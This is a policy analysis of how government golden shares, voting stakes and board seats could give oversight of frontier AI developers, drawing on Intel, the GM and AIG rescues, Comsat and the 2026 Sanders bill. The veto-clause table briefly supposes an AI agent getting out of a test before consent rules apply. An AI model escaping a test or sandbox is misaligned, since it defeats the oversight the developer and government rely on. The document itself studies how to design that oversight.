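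The clause therefore has to use quantities that the company can measure before the danger appears. The price floor in U.S. Steel's charter is a helpful precedent because it applies to an average over any six months rather than to a single sale. A training clause could likewise count all the computation that goes into a model, so a developer could not avoid the veto by splitting one run into several. Executive Order 14110 used a reporting threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations.

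| Act needing consent | What the clause could measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | Total computation, including any earlier model that the new one builds on | A more efficient method that produces dangerous abilities below the threshold |
| Use inside the company | The first time a model works as an agent with access to the company's own network | An agent that gets out of a test before then |
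| Transfer of weights | Any copy that leaves a list of secure sites | Theft, because a thief does not ask for consent |
| Release | The first access for anyone outside the company | New tools that make a released model more dangerous |

A veto over release is the easiest to draft but probably the least adequate, since it would not have prevented the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A veto over internal use would apply earlier, but might still have been too late for some of those incidents. A veto over training runs would apply earliest, when the government has the least evidence about what the model will do and would have to judge the developer's precautions instead.

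The list could also protect safety commitments that a developer has already made. Just as U.S. Steel needs consent to reduce its promised investment, a developer might need consent to weaken its published safety policy or skip a test that the policy requires. This is as close as a veto could come to imposing a duty, since it would stop the company from formally dropping a test, but it would not ensure that the company ran the test well.

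The government would need to know when one of these acts was about to happen. Lutnick could rely on an announcement at Granite City, but a training run can take place without the public noticing. The board seat would give the government some information, but some developers' boards may not decide on releases. U.S. Steel's security committee may be a better model than its government director, because its job is to check compliance and report to the government. For an AI developer, the committee would need technical staff and access to records of computing use and test results.

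Who holds the share may matter more than the wording. Kimmitt works on international trade, which is relevant to steel but would not help him judge whether a model could assist a cyberattack. An agency that tests models could make a better decision, and naming it in the charter would make it harder for a president to decide personally. However, a president who controls the agency could still press its officials to consent or refuse.

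If the company asks for consent, a refusal takes effect at once. If it does not ask, declaring the act void would work for a merger and perhaps for a contract to sell the weights, but a court cannot undo a finished training run. The company could shut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. To prevent an unapproved training run or release of weights, the government would need a court order beforehand or a penalty large enough to deter the company.

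The clause must also specify what happens if the holder does not reply. U.S. Steel needs written consent, so silence blocks the decision. For AI models, this rule could leave every product waiting for a small, overworked office, and the developer would have good reason to complain. Under the Belgian rules, the decision goes ahead unless the minister objects in time. This is fairer to the company, but an office without enough experts would let dangerous models through by default. A reasonable compromise might be for silence to block the few largest training runs and transfers of weights but allow ordinary releases.

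A frontier developer also has little reason to issue such a share. Nippon Steel accepted one because it would otherwise have lost a purchase worth about $15 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not need the government's approval for a takeover. A large foreign investment in either might require a CFIUS review, but section 721 ties any conditions to the risks that the investment itself creates, so the review would be a poor basis for a veto over dangers that exist whoever owns the company. The government would probably have to offer something in exchange, such as money, land or computing power.

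The legal structure would be less of a problem, because a developer can give special powers to a body with no financial interest in it. Anthropic, for example, has such a trust, which appoints most of its directors.

The government can already delay some releases without a golden share, through previews of up to thirty days and requests like the one that limited GPT-5.6. A share would add most where those powers do not reach, especially over training, internal use and transfers of weights. It would also be harder to abolish than an executive order. But a new president who opposed the policy could leave the share in place and have its new holder consent to everything.

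## Ordinary government shareholdings: votes, board seats and past practice

Company law determines what a government can do with the votes from its ordinary shares. OpenAI, Anthropic and Intel are all Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, even a shareholder with most of the votes cannot normally order a company to delay a model's release, and has to elect directors who will order the delay.

### What 5%, 25% and 50% can do

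Board seats usually go to the candidates with the most votes. A group with just over half the votes cast can therefore fill every seat, leaving none for a group with 49%. Some charters let shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate, so a 25% holder could fill about a quarter of the seats. Large companies rarely use this system.

The board must generally propose a merger or charter change, and the holders of a majority of all shares must approve it. Unvoted shares therefore count against the proposal, which helps a large minority holder that opposes it. Intel (2026) reports that 79.11% of its shares took part in its May 2026 annual meeting. If turnout on a merger were the same, a government that opposed it with 25% of the shares would leave at most 54.11% in favour. To block the deal, it would need allies holding a little over 4% of the shares.

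The table assumes one vote per share and the same turnout.

| Stake | Electing directors | Mergers and charter changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Cannot fill a seat without many allies | Needs allies with about 24% to block |
| 25% | May decide a close contest, but loses if the other voters unite | Needs allies with about 4% to block |
| 50% | Fills every seat, because it has about 63% of the votes cast | Can block, but needs one more share to approve |
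| Over 50% | Fills every seat at any turnout | Can approve or block whatever the board proposes |

A company's charter can change these results. If it requires two-thirds approval for a decision, a holder of just over a third can block that decision alone. If it puts only a third of the board up for election each year, a new majority owner may need two annual meetings to gain control, which is a long time in AI development.

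Any shareholder, whatever the size of their stake, can ask to inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since a change in Delaware law in 2025, this right has mostly covered formal papers such as board minutes. The process can also be slow. Paisner (2026), an Intel shareholder, recounts in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* that he asked for records about the government's stake in November 2025 and that Intel at first refused. He later obtained some internal documents and sued in March 2026. Intel still withheld papers on a defence programme, citing confidentiality. At a frontier developer, the right to inspect records would probably not cover safety test results that had never gone to the board. A director can see far more, so a government may learn more from having one board seat than from owning a large block of shares.

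### When founders hold extra votes

Suppose a developer has 100 million shares and a government buys 25 million of them. If every share has one vote, the government has 25% of the votes. But suppose the founders own 20 million shares with ten votes each. They then have 200 million votes against 80 million for everyone else, and the government's 25 million votes are about 9% of the total. If the government owned half the company's shares, it would have about 18%. Even if it bought every share the founders did not own, it would have less than 29% and could not elect a director against their wishes.

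Delaware law gives holders of ordinary shares some protection. A charter change that would harm the special rights of one class of shares generally also needs a majority vote of that class. In this example, a government with just over 40 million ordinary shares could block such a change, but not a merger.

A government would have to negotiate for a board seat at Anthropic or OpenAI, where a trust and a foundation choose most or all of the directors. Mayer Brown's *USG Equity in the Critical Minerals Sector* (2026), a law firm's presentation, lists terms that federal agencies can obtain when they invest in mining companies. They include one or two directors, observers at board meetings, and vetoes over mergers, charter changes and large debts. These terms mainly protect the value of the investment, but a government could use the same form of agreement to obtain a veto over changes that weaken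 a safety policy.

### What directors owe the company

Directors have a duty to decide carefully and to be loyal to the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely overrule a decision that directors made on good information and without a personal interest. A board may therefore delay a risky model if it thinks this is better for the company in the long run, but it is equally free to release it.

Directors can be liable for ignoring safety altogether. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, caused a deadly listeria outbreak, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against its directors because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A frontier developer's board that never discussed dangerous models might face a similar claim. But these cases usually depend on breaches of the law, and AI developers have far fewer binding safety rules than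 food companies.

A director appointed by the government owes the same duties as the other directors. Elson (2017) describes such a director as "caught in a precarious position". The appointing official may expect the director to put the public first and to report what the board discusses, but the director may not be free to do either without the company's agreement.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to put safety first. They must balance profit, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. OpenAI went further in a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general that requires its directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

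Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. Shareholders can sue only if those suing together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. A government with a 5% stake would easily qualify, but so would many other investors. If the government sued, it would probably lose, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have approved.

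### Intel: from grants to shares

The Intel deal shows what the US government asked for when it negotiated a large shareholding. By August 2025 the government had promised Intel money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, but had not yet paid most of it. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August describes how the two sides exchanged those payments for shares.

| Payment to Intel | Shares for the government | Price per share |
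|---|---|---|
| $5.695 billion left from the main grant | 274.6 million, issued when the deal closed | $20.74 |
| $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence | 158.7 million, held in escrow until Intel receives the money | $20.00 |
| **$8.870 billion in total** | **433.3 million** | **$20.47 on average** |

Intel announced this as a 9.9% stake, which is the number of new shares as a percentage of those that existed before the deal. Once Intel had issued all the new shares, they would make up about 9% of the company. By March 2026, further share issues had reduced this to 8.6%.

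The government has no seat on Intel's board, no special right to information, and little freedom in how it votes. It must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, and against any proposal the board does not recommend. It can vote freely if the vote concerns a breach of the deal, would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, or would seriously weaken Intel's ability to keep its side of the deal. It also does not have to vote in a way that breaks the law.

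These terms strengthen Intel's management against its other shareholders. All 433.3 million shares would have been about 11% of those represented at the May 2026 meeting. Paisner argues that the board should have made the government's shares non-voting instead of taking the votes for itself. If a frontier developer obtained the same terms, and its board opposed an investor proposal for a report on the dangers of its models, the government would normally have to vote against the proposal.

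The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. They cover another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but the government can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. Intel can still sell the business, but a sale would be expensive for its other shareholders if the share price were well above $20. An AI developer could similarly issue warrants that the government could use if the developer stopped outside testing of its models. This deterrent would weaken if the share price fell, which might be when the developer was most tempted to save money on safety.

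Passive shares may still come with informal influence. In August 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale, and Lutnick approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). The shares may not have been the reason for the call. Trump had publicly demanded Tan's resignation two weeks before the 2025 deal, so Tan would have had reason to consult the government even if it had owned no shares.

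### Did the government trade conditions for passive shares?

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the government dropped several terms from the main grant agreement, including the remaining project milestones, its right to a share of each project's cash flow above a certain level, and workforce requirements that went beyond the law. Before the deal, according to Paisner, the Commerce Department could suspend or end payments if Intel missed the final deadline for completing a project.

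Some conditions survived. Intel still cannot use the money for dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding production in certain countries, on research and licensing with certain foreign organisations, and on selling control of the company to prohibited buyers. If Intel breaks the surviving CHIPS Act rules, the government may be able to recover some or all of the awards. The government gave up most of its say over what Intel built, but a senator exaggerated in complaining that the money came with "no meaningful strings attached", in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

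Semafor reported that the government's investment had returned 375% by August 2026. Enforcing the milestones had also become less important, because Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible projects. But a safety condition must remain in force after the government has paid out the money, and in this case an administration dropped its predecessor's conditions within days and without a vote in Congress.

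Many of the other recent stakes are in mining. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How the US Is Using Equity Stakes to Support Domestic Critical Minerals* lists government stakes of 15% in MP Materials, which produces rare earths, 10% in Trilogy Metals, and 5% each in Lithium Americas and its mining joint venture. An earlier CFR count covered twenty-nine deals. The Commerce Department took part in sixteen, the Defense Department in seven and the government's development bank in six. These investments are mainly meant to secure supplies, so they provide little evidence about using shares to make a company more cautious.

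### General Motors, Chrysler and AIG

The US government had far more voting power in some of the companies it rescued after the 2008 financial crisis. It came to own about 61% of General Motors (GM), about 10% of Chrysler and, by early 2011, 92% of the insurer AIG. In most of the companies it rescued, however, it avoided having votes. For example, it bought non-voting shares in 707 banks (Davidoff 2011).

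In 2009 the Obama administration said that, as a shareholder, it would set conditions before investing and then leave daily management alone. It would vote only on central matters, such as choosing directors and major transactions, and would sell its shares as soon as practical. It sold its last shares in Chrysler in 2011, in AIG in 2012 and in GM in 2013.

This policy still allowed major intervention at the start. The government forced out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009, when it was only a lender. It then chose most of the reorganised company's directors. Within five months of GM's exit from bankruptcy, those directors had replaced Wagoner's successor. A government that can choose a board may therefore change a company's leadership without managing the company day to day.

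The limits on executive pay came mainly from legislation, not from the government's votes as a shareholder. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses it had promised in contracts, although the government already had a claim to nearly 80% of the company. Congress had tightened the pay rules for rescued companies the month before, and the Treasury appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to review pay at the seven that had received exceptional help. That October he used his legal power over pay to cut cash pay for their top earners by roughly 90% on average.

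*When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (Kahan and Rock, 2011) examines how the usual investor protections work when the government controls a company. Minority shareholders can normally sue a controlling owner who abuses its power, but sovereign immunity blocks many lawsuits against the government, and federal law only partly makes up for this. The paper considers holding the shares in a trust or through a separate management company, but finds that neither legal structures set up in advance nor later court review offers much protection against political interference. It concludes that the government must either develop new ways of holding itself accountable or sell quickly.

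Some interference of the kind Kahan and Rock feared did happen. In June 2009 GM planned to close a parts warehouse in Massachusetts, but kept it open after a call from Barney Frank, the local congressman who chaired the House committee overseeing the financial rescue. The administration mostly limited the problem by selling its shares, as the paper advised. But selling would not work for a shareholding intended to make AI safer, because the government would need to keep the shares for as long as the developer was building dangerous models.

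The size of stake that amounts to control is also debatable. The government's stake in Citigroup peaked at about a third. Kahan and Rock include the bank among the companies the government controlled, while Davidoff calls the stake non-controlling. They may disagree because the government was also a regulator and lender, which could give its shares more influence than the same shares would have in private hands.

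Older evidence on how government ownership affects a business is more encouraging. Kole and Mulherin (1997), in *The Government as a Shareholder*, studied companies that the US government took from enemy owners during the Second World War. The companies performed about as well as private ones in the same industries. Directors changed unusually often, but senior managers mostly stayed. A government that wants a developer to behave differently may therefore need to do more than change the board.

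### Comsat: directors without shares

A government can also obtain board seats by law, without buying any shares. *Public Law 87-624* (1962) authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a commercial satellite system. The law made Comsat a for-profit company and stated that it was not a government agency. The President appointed its first board, with the Senate's consent, and afterwards chose three of its fifteen directors. According to the White House (1975), telephone and telegraph companies then elected six of the remaining directors, and the other shareholders elected six.

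This arrangement would avoid the problem of founders with extra votes, because the seats do not depend on shares. But three directors could not outvote the other twelve, and the government did not rely on them alone. The Act also required the President to review the company's activities continuously, and gave federal regulators powers over it. Comsat was a new company, and anyone who invested in it knew about the presidential directors. A law that imposed directors on an existing developer would face much stronger opposition from its shareholders, and probably a court challenge.

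### What foreign state funds already own

Foreign governments already have small stakes in frontier developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic. None of them is publicly known to have a board seat or a veto, though their investment agreements may contain undisclosed terms.

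These funds have good reason to stay passive. CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment, can examine even a small stake in an American company with critical technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to confidential technical information, or a role in important decisions about the technology. But investors can have influence without formal rights. In a 2025 memo to staff, published by Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that Gulf investors could gain some soft power because the company might hope to raise more money from them later. The US government could influence a developer in the same way, though only while the developer needed to raise money.

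### Does the government have authority to own shares?

A federal agency needs authority from Congress to acquire property, including shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* names the Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration among the few agencies that clearly have authority to take equity. For other deals, the Trump administration has relied on laws such as the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, which earlier administrations used for grants, loans and other subsidies. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, finds that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely justifications fail.

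Paisner wants a court to cancel the Intel deal for this reason. The government moved the case to federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel had warned investors that the government or a court might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

An earlier case over AIG shows that such a deal can survive even if it was unlawful. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand nearly 80% of AIG in return for a loan, but awarded the shareholders nothing, because the company would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later held that the shareholders had no right to bring that claim.

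Congress may settle the question for future deals. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would authorise equity stakes (Reason, *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies*, 2026), while senators have proposed limits on the Pentagon's investments (Williams, *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Opponents were still lobbying in November against writing such stakes into law (R Street Institute, *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes*). Democrats are less divided over the principle than one might expect, because some progressives hope to use the government's stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election (Mueller, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, 2026).

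To go beyond a passive stake, the government may need a more specific law. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 restricts the use of companies to carry out government work. The U.S. Code's *Establishing and acquiring corporations* provision lets an agency establish or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it.

Two Justice Department opinions explain where the limit may lie. *Applicability of Government Corporation Control Act to “Gain Sharing Benefit” Agreement* (2000) found that NASA's plan to take payments linked to a media company's share price was not an acquisition, because NASA would have neither ownership nor legal control. *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), which concerns a semiconductor research body, adds that acquiring a company typically means buying enough shares to control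 it in practice. It also finds that the Commerce Secretary's general power under the CHIPS Act to enter into "other transactions" is far too vague to authorise the creation of a company.

A stake like the one in Intel would probably not count as an acquisition. A majority stake in a frontier developer might, and if the government used it to make the company carry out public policy, the company might also be acting as an agency. Under the 2000 opinion, whether it is an agency depends on who created the company, how far the government controls it, who funds it and what it is for. A private developer with mostly private funding would still have a good case that it was not an agency. But the more control a government takes for the sake of safety, the more it needs clear authority from Congress.

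### When the Constitution binds the company

The US Constitution restrains the government but generally not private companies. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for the purposes of free speech, even though the law that created Amtrak said it was not a government agency. Amtrak had refused to let an artist, Michael Lebron, put a political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. The court ruled as it did because Congress had created Amtrak by a special law, to pursue government objectives, and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

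OpenAI and Anthropic would not meet this test merely because the government bought shares, since private founders created them. Temporary control may not be enough either. A federal agency had been running the mortgage company Fannie Mae since 2008, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the company was not part of the government, because the agency's control was not permanent. The risk would be greatest if Congress created a new national AI company and gave the President most of the board seats.

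Such a company could find some safety measures harder to defend. Users might argue that its refusal to produce certain text was censorship, or that monitoring their conversations for signs of misuse was an unlawful search. The company could probably keep rules that did not favour one political view over another. Lebron lost when his case returned to the lower court, because the court found Amtrak's ban on political advertising at that site reasonable and neutral.

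## The 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI developers

The main proposals of 2026 would give the public part of the existing AI developers, or part of the money those developers make, rather than create a new national AI company. Only Senator Bernie Sanders's bill explains what the government could do with its shareholder votes.

| Proposal | What the public would get | Votes and board seats | Power over safety |
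|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund, April 2026 | A share in a diversified national fund | None reported | None apparent |
| OpenAI's 5% plan, July 2026 | Donated shares, perhaps with similar gifts from rivals | Undecided | Very little while OpenAI's foundation chooses the board |
| President Trump's "partnership", June 2026 | Shares in leading developers | None reported | None apparent |
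| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Investment accounts that could hold stakes in AI companies | None | None from the accounts, but a separate proposal would let the government block dangerous releases |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | Half the equity of large AI companies | Half the votes, and as many seats as they can win | Could block some decisions and might control the board |

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% plan

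OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, The Next Web reported in *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. OpenAI published its own version on 6 April 2026 in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper proposed a public wealth fund, faster construction of the electrical grid and new social programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The website corsummit describes a nationally managed fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest in AI developers and other businesses. Altman called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

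A fund like this would hold small stakes in many companies. Its managers would have few votes at any one developer and no particular reason to learn how that developer tests its models.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). Under the plan, OpenAI would donate the shares and rivals, possibly including Anthropic, Google and Meta, would make similar gifts. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were "very preliminary". The shares might go into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The deal would probably need an act of Congress.

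The $42.6 billion gift would come to $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 5% annually would send each person about $6 a year.

The shares would also give the government very little power over safety. The Next Web notes that nobody has settled what votes they would carry. Even with full voting rights, the government could not elect a director, because OpenAI's foundation appoints and removes all of them. OpenAI could also give the government a right to see test results or a veto over releases, but no such offer has been reported.

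Some observers suspect OpenAI wants influence over the government. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the plan looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. Altman's stated reason is that a stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. Both motives could be real, but if the sceptics are right, a donated stake could weaken the pressure on OpenAI to be careful.

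### What Trump and Anthropic have said

On 5 June Trump told reporters that the public could have "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible participants, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which describes Anthropic as "sitting it out". Later that month he said a stake would make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He was still considering a stake in September. His reported remarks are about money and public support for AI and don't mention power over testing or release.

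Trump had already called for a national sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, in a February 2025 executive order. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. The talks with AI developers had produced no publicly known deal, order or formal refusal by early December 2026.

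Sanders's bill names Anthropic as a supporter of an AI wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. The bill quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which lists such funds among nine categories of ideas and says that the ideas are not necessarily the company's positions. The post also says that government investment could "shape the sector's behavior" but does not explain how.

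In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic supports expanding existing investment accounts if unemployment reaches about 5%, and allowing them to hold more than index funds, the only investments currently permitted. It mentions sovereign wealth funds only as a possibility if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, a case in which it is less certain of the right answers. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

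Anthropic keeps its policies for sharing the wealth separate from its safety framework, which includes independent evaluation and government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Sanders would use public stakes in AI developers both to share the wealth and to control the risk.

### What the Sanders bill would take

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". The bill defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. It would cover many chipmakers and data centre companies as well as frontier developers, but would not cover a developer that had trained a dangerous model and had little revenue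 so far.

Each company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any with extra votes, so founders could not keep control through special shares. At Anthropic, for instance, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would fall to about 25%.

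Under Sanders's tax, which he describes as one-time, a company would also owe the fund a matching share for every share it issued later, including shares it gave to employees. If a developer sold $10 billion of new shares to investors at a fair price, about $5 billion in value would move from the existing private owners to the fund. Frontier developers raise very large sums to pay for computing power, so the matching requirement could slow them down more reliably than the government's votes, unless they borrowed the money instead.

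Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work, so Alphabet would have to split off Google DeepMind. When Sanders released the bill in June, Roll Call (2026) noted that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

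### Who would use the votes

A seven-member commission within the Treasury would manage the fund and cast its votes. The President would nominate the commissioners for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three). No more than four could belong to one party, but the minority party would not supply a list.

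According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one commissioner would represent "AI safety expertise". The bill itself requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems, so a former product manager at a frontier developer could qualify after two years away from the industry. Another commissioner would represent public safety or national security and would not need to know anything about AI.

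The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them. Delaying a model might protect the public but leave its developer short of money, and the commission could defend either delaying the model or allowing its release.

The bill is stronger on directors' duties. The fund's directors would have to advance the five goals even when this hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. This would free them from the ordinary duties that can make it hard for a government-appointed director to vote for an expensive delay.

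Another provision, which could hinder safety, would bar the commission from using its votes at two competing companies in a way that coordinated their competitive conduct. If OpenAI would accept a delay only when Anthropic did too, the commission might break this rule by voting for both delays. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the fund's directors would all have the same goals.

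### Why half the votes can block but may not command

If private investors hold 100 of a company's shares and the fund holds the other 100, each with one vote, the fund can block a merger but needs one more share to approve one, as with any 50% stake.

The outcome of an election for directors would depend on turnout. If all the private shareholders voted together, the result would be a tie and the existing directors would normally stay. If even one of them failed to vote, the fund could choose the whole board. The fund might therefore control a large listed company, where many shares go unvoted, but be unable to replace the directors of a developer whose founders and investors voted together.

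Holding half the board seats would still not, by itself, give the fund the power to delay a model's release. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised "equal representation" on each board, though the bill guarantees only as many seats as the fund's shares entitle it to. Suppose the fund held five of ten seats. Its directors could defeat anything that needed the board's approval, because the other five votes would not be a majority. But they could not order a delay, and if the chief executive already had authority to release models, a tied board would leave that authority in place. The fund's directors could stop a release only if the company's rules required the board to approve it first, and they would need a sixth vote to add such a rule.

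If the company bought back one private share, the tie would break, because the fund would have 100 of the remaining 199 votes. A company that underpaid the tax would owe extra shares as a penalty, enough to give the fund at least 60%. Well-advised companies would avoid both the buyback and the underpayment.

The bill does not make clear what would happen to the special powers that outside bodies hold at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a class of stock carries the right to appoint directors, the fund would receive half of that class and could deadlock appointments. If the right comes from elsewhere in the company's rules, the bill does not clearly override it, so the fund might own half of OpenAI but be unable to appoint any directors.

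### How a delay would affect the dividend

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, proposes an annual payout of 5%. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If, purely for illustration, delaying a model cut the fund's value by 10% for a year, the payout would fall by $35 billion, or roughly $100 per American.

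The loss could be much smaller. Under the bill, the payout depends on the fund's average month-end value, so a 10% fall that lasted three months would reduce the payout by 2.5%, or about $26 per person. A delay at one developer might also leave the rest of the fund unharmed, or even help that developer's competitors. According to the bill, Alaska's payment from its oil fund fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, so $100 is not a large change for a scheme of this kind. But voters could easily blame the commission if their payment fell after it had delayed a model.

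Raising the cash for the public's payments may create a stronger conflict. The fund would hold shares, and many AI companies pay no dividends. To get $350 billion a year from dividends, the fund would need the companies to pay out $700 billion, because private owners would receive the other half. The fund could instead sell 5% of its shares each year, but its holding would fall to about 47.5% after the first year and it would lose its guaranteed power to block mergers. A commission that wanted to keep both its votes and the public's payments would have good reason to press developers for more revenue, which is hard to do while also holding back their products.

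Congress would have to appropriate the money for the payments each year. This could protect the commission from some of the pressure, or give members of Congress a regular chance to complain about delays.

### The case for public ownership

Sanders argues that the public should have a say in decisions that could change everyone's life, and that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A company's directors can question a plan before it becomes a product, without needing a new law for each new danger. But regulation can also give the public a say, without ownership. Axios quotes Altman himself as writing that citizens and their representatives "must make the rules". The bill does not avoid the political difficulty of regulation, because a Congress willing to take half of every large AI company would surely be willing to require safety tests as well.

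Sanders makes a separate argument about sharing the gains. He says developers trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own part of the result. Critics reply that an ordinary tax could share the money without putting government directors on boards. Sanders prefers stock because he thinks it is worth far more than the companies' current profits. This is a good reason for the public to want shares, but it doesn't justify attaching votes to them.

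Public ownership might also improve a developer's incentives. Investors can lose no more than they put in, while a cyberattack or an epidemic that a model made possible could harm millions of people who own no shares. An owner that represented all those people would, in principle, take all of that harm into account. However, commissioners would make the decisions, and they would see the fund's value every month but might never have evidence of a disaster they had prevented.

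Sanders also says that if AI companies lost value, they, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, and the bill bars the fund from bailing out failing companies. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in their value, and payments to the public would shrink.

### Offshoring and political control

Critics fear that a 50% tax would drive developers abroad, perhaps to countries with weaker safety rules. To cover companies that move only on paper, the bill would treat a foreign company that took over an American AI business as American if the former owners kept more than half the shares, or if the group still had its management and significant business in the United States. Groups with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt. The rules also could not stop researchers from leaving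 to join a foreign company, or investors from funding one. Established developers might stay because data centres are hard to move, but new developers might start in other countries.

American Action Forum's main objection is political. It fears favouritism from any government stake, and it expects other directors to change their votes to avoid retaliation. DeHaven adds that the government could not be a neutral owner because it also buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies.

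The bill's safeguards would help somewhat. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one until five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes every quarter, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have weakened similar protections against removal at other agencies, so a president might be able to dismiss commissioners who refused to cooperate. Published votes would also reveal little about what a fund director had said to a chief executive in private.

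### A tax or a taking?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Reason (2026) calls Sanders's tax a "seizure". Shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. If a court ruled that this was a taking, the government would owe the owners roughly the value of the stake, which is $7 trillion for half the industry, and paying that would defeat the purpose of the bill.

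Defenders answer that this is a tax, and that the Constitution lets Congress tax without compensating anyone. The Supreme Court repeated in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes are not takings. But in *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), the Court left room for an exception when a supposed tax is so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation.

The companies would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal price-support programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year, and the Court ruled that this was a taking. The government could reply that the programme was not a tax, and that it made growers give up goods they already owned. Sanders's bill accepts only new shares, which may help the second argument.

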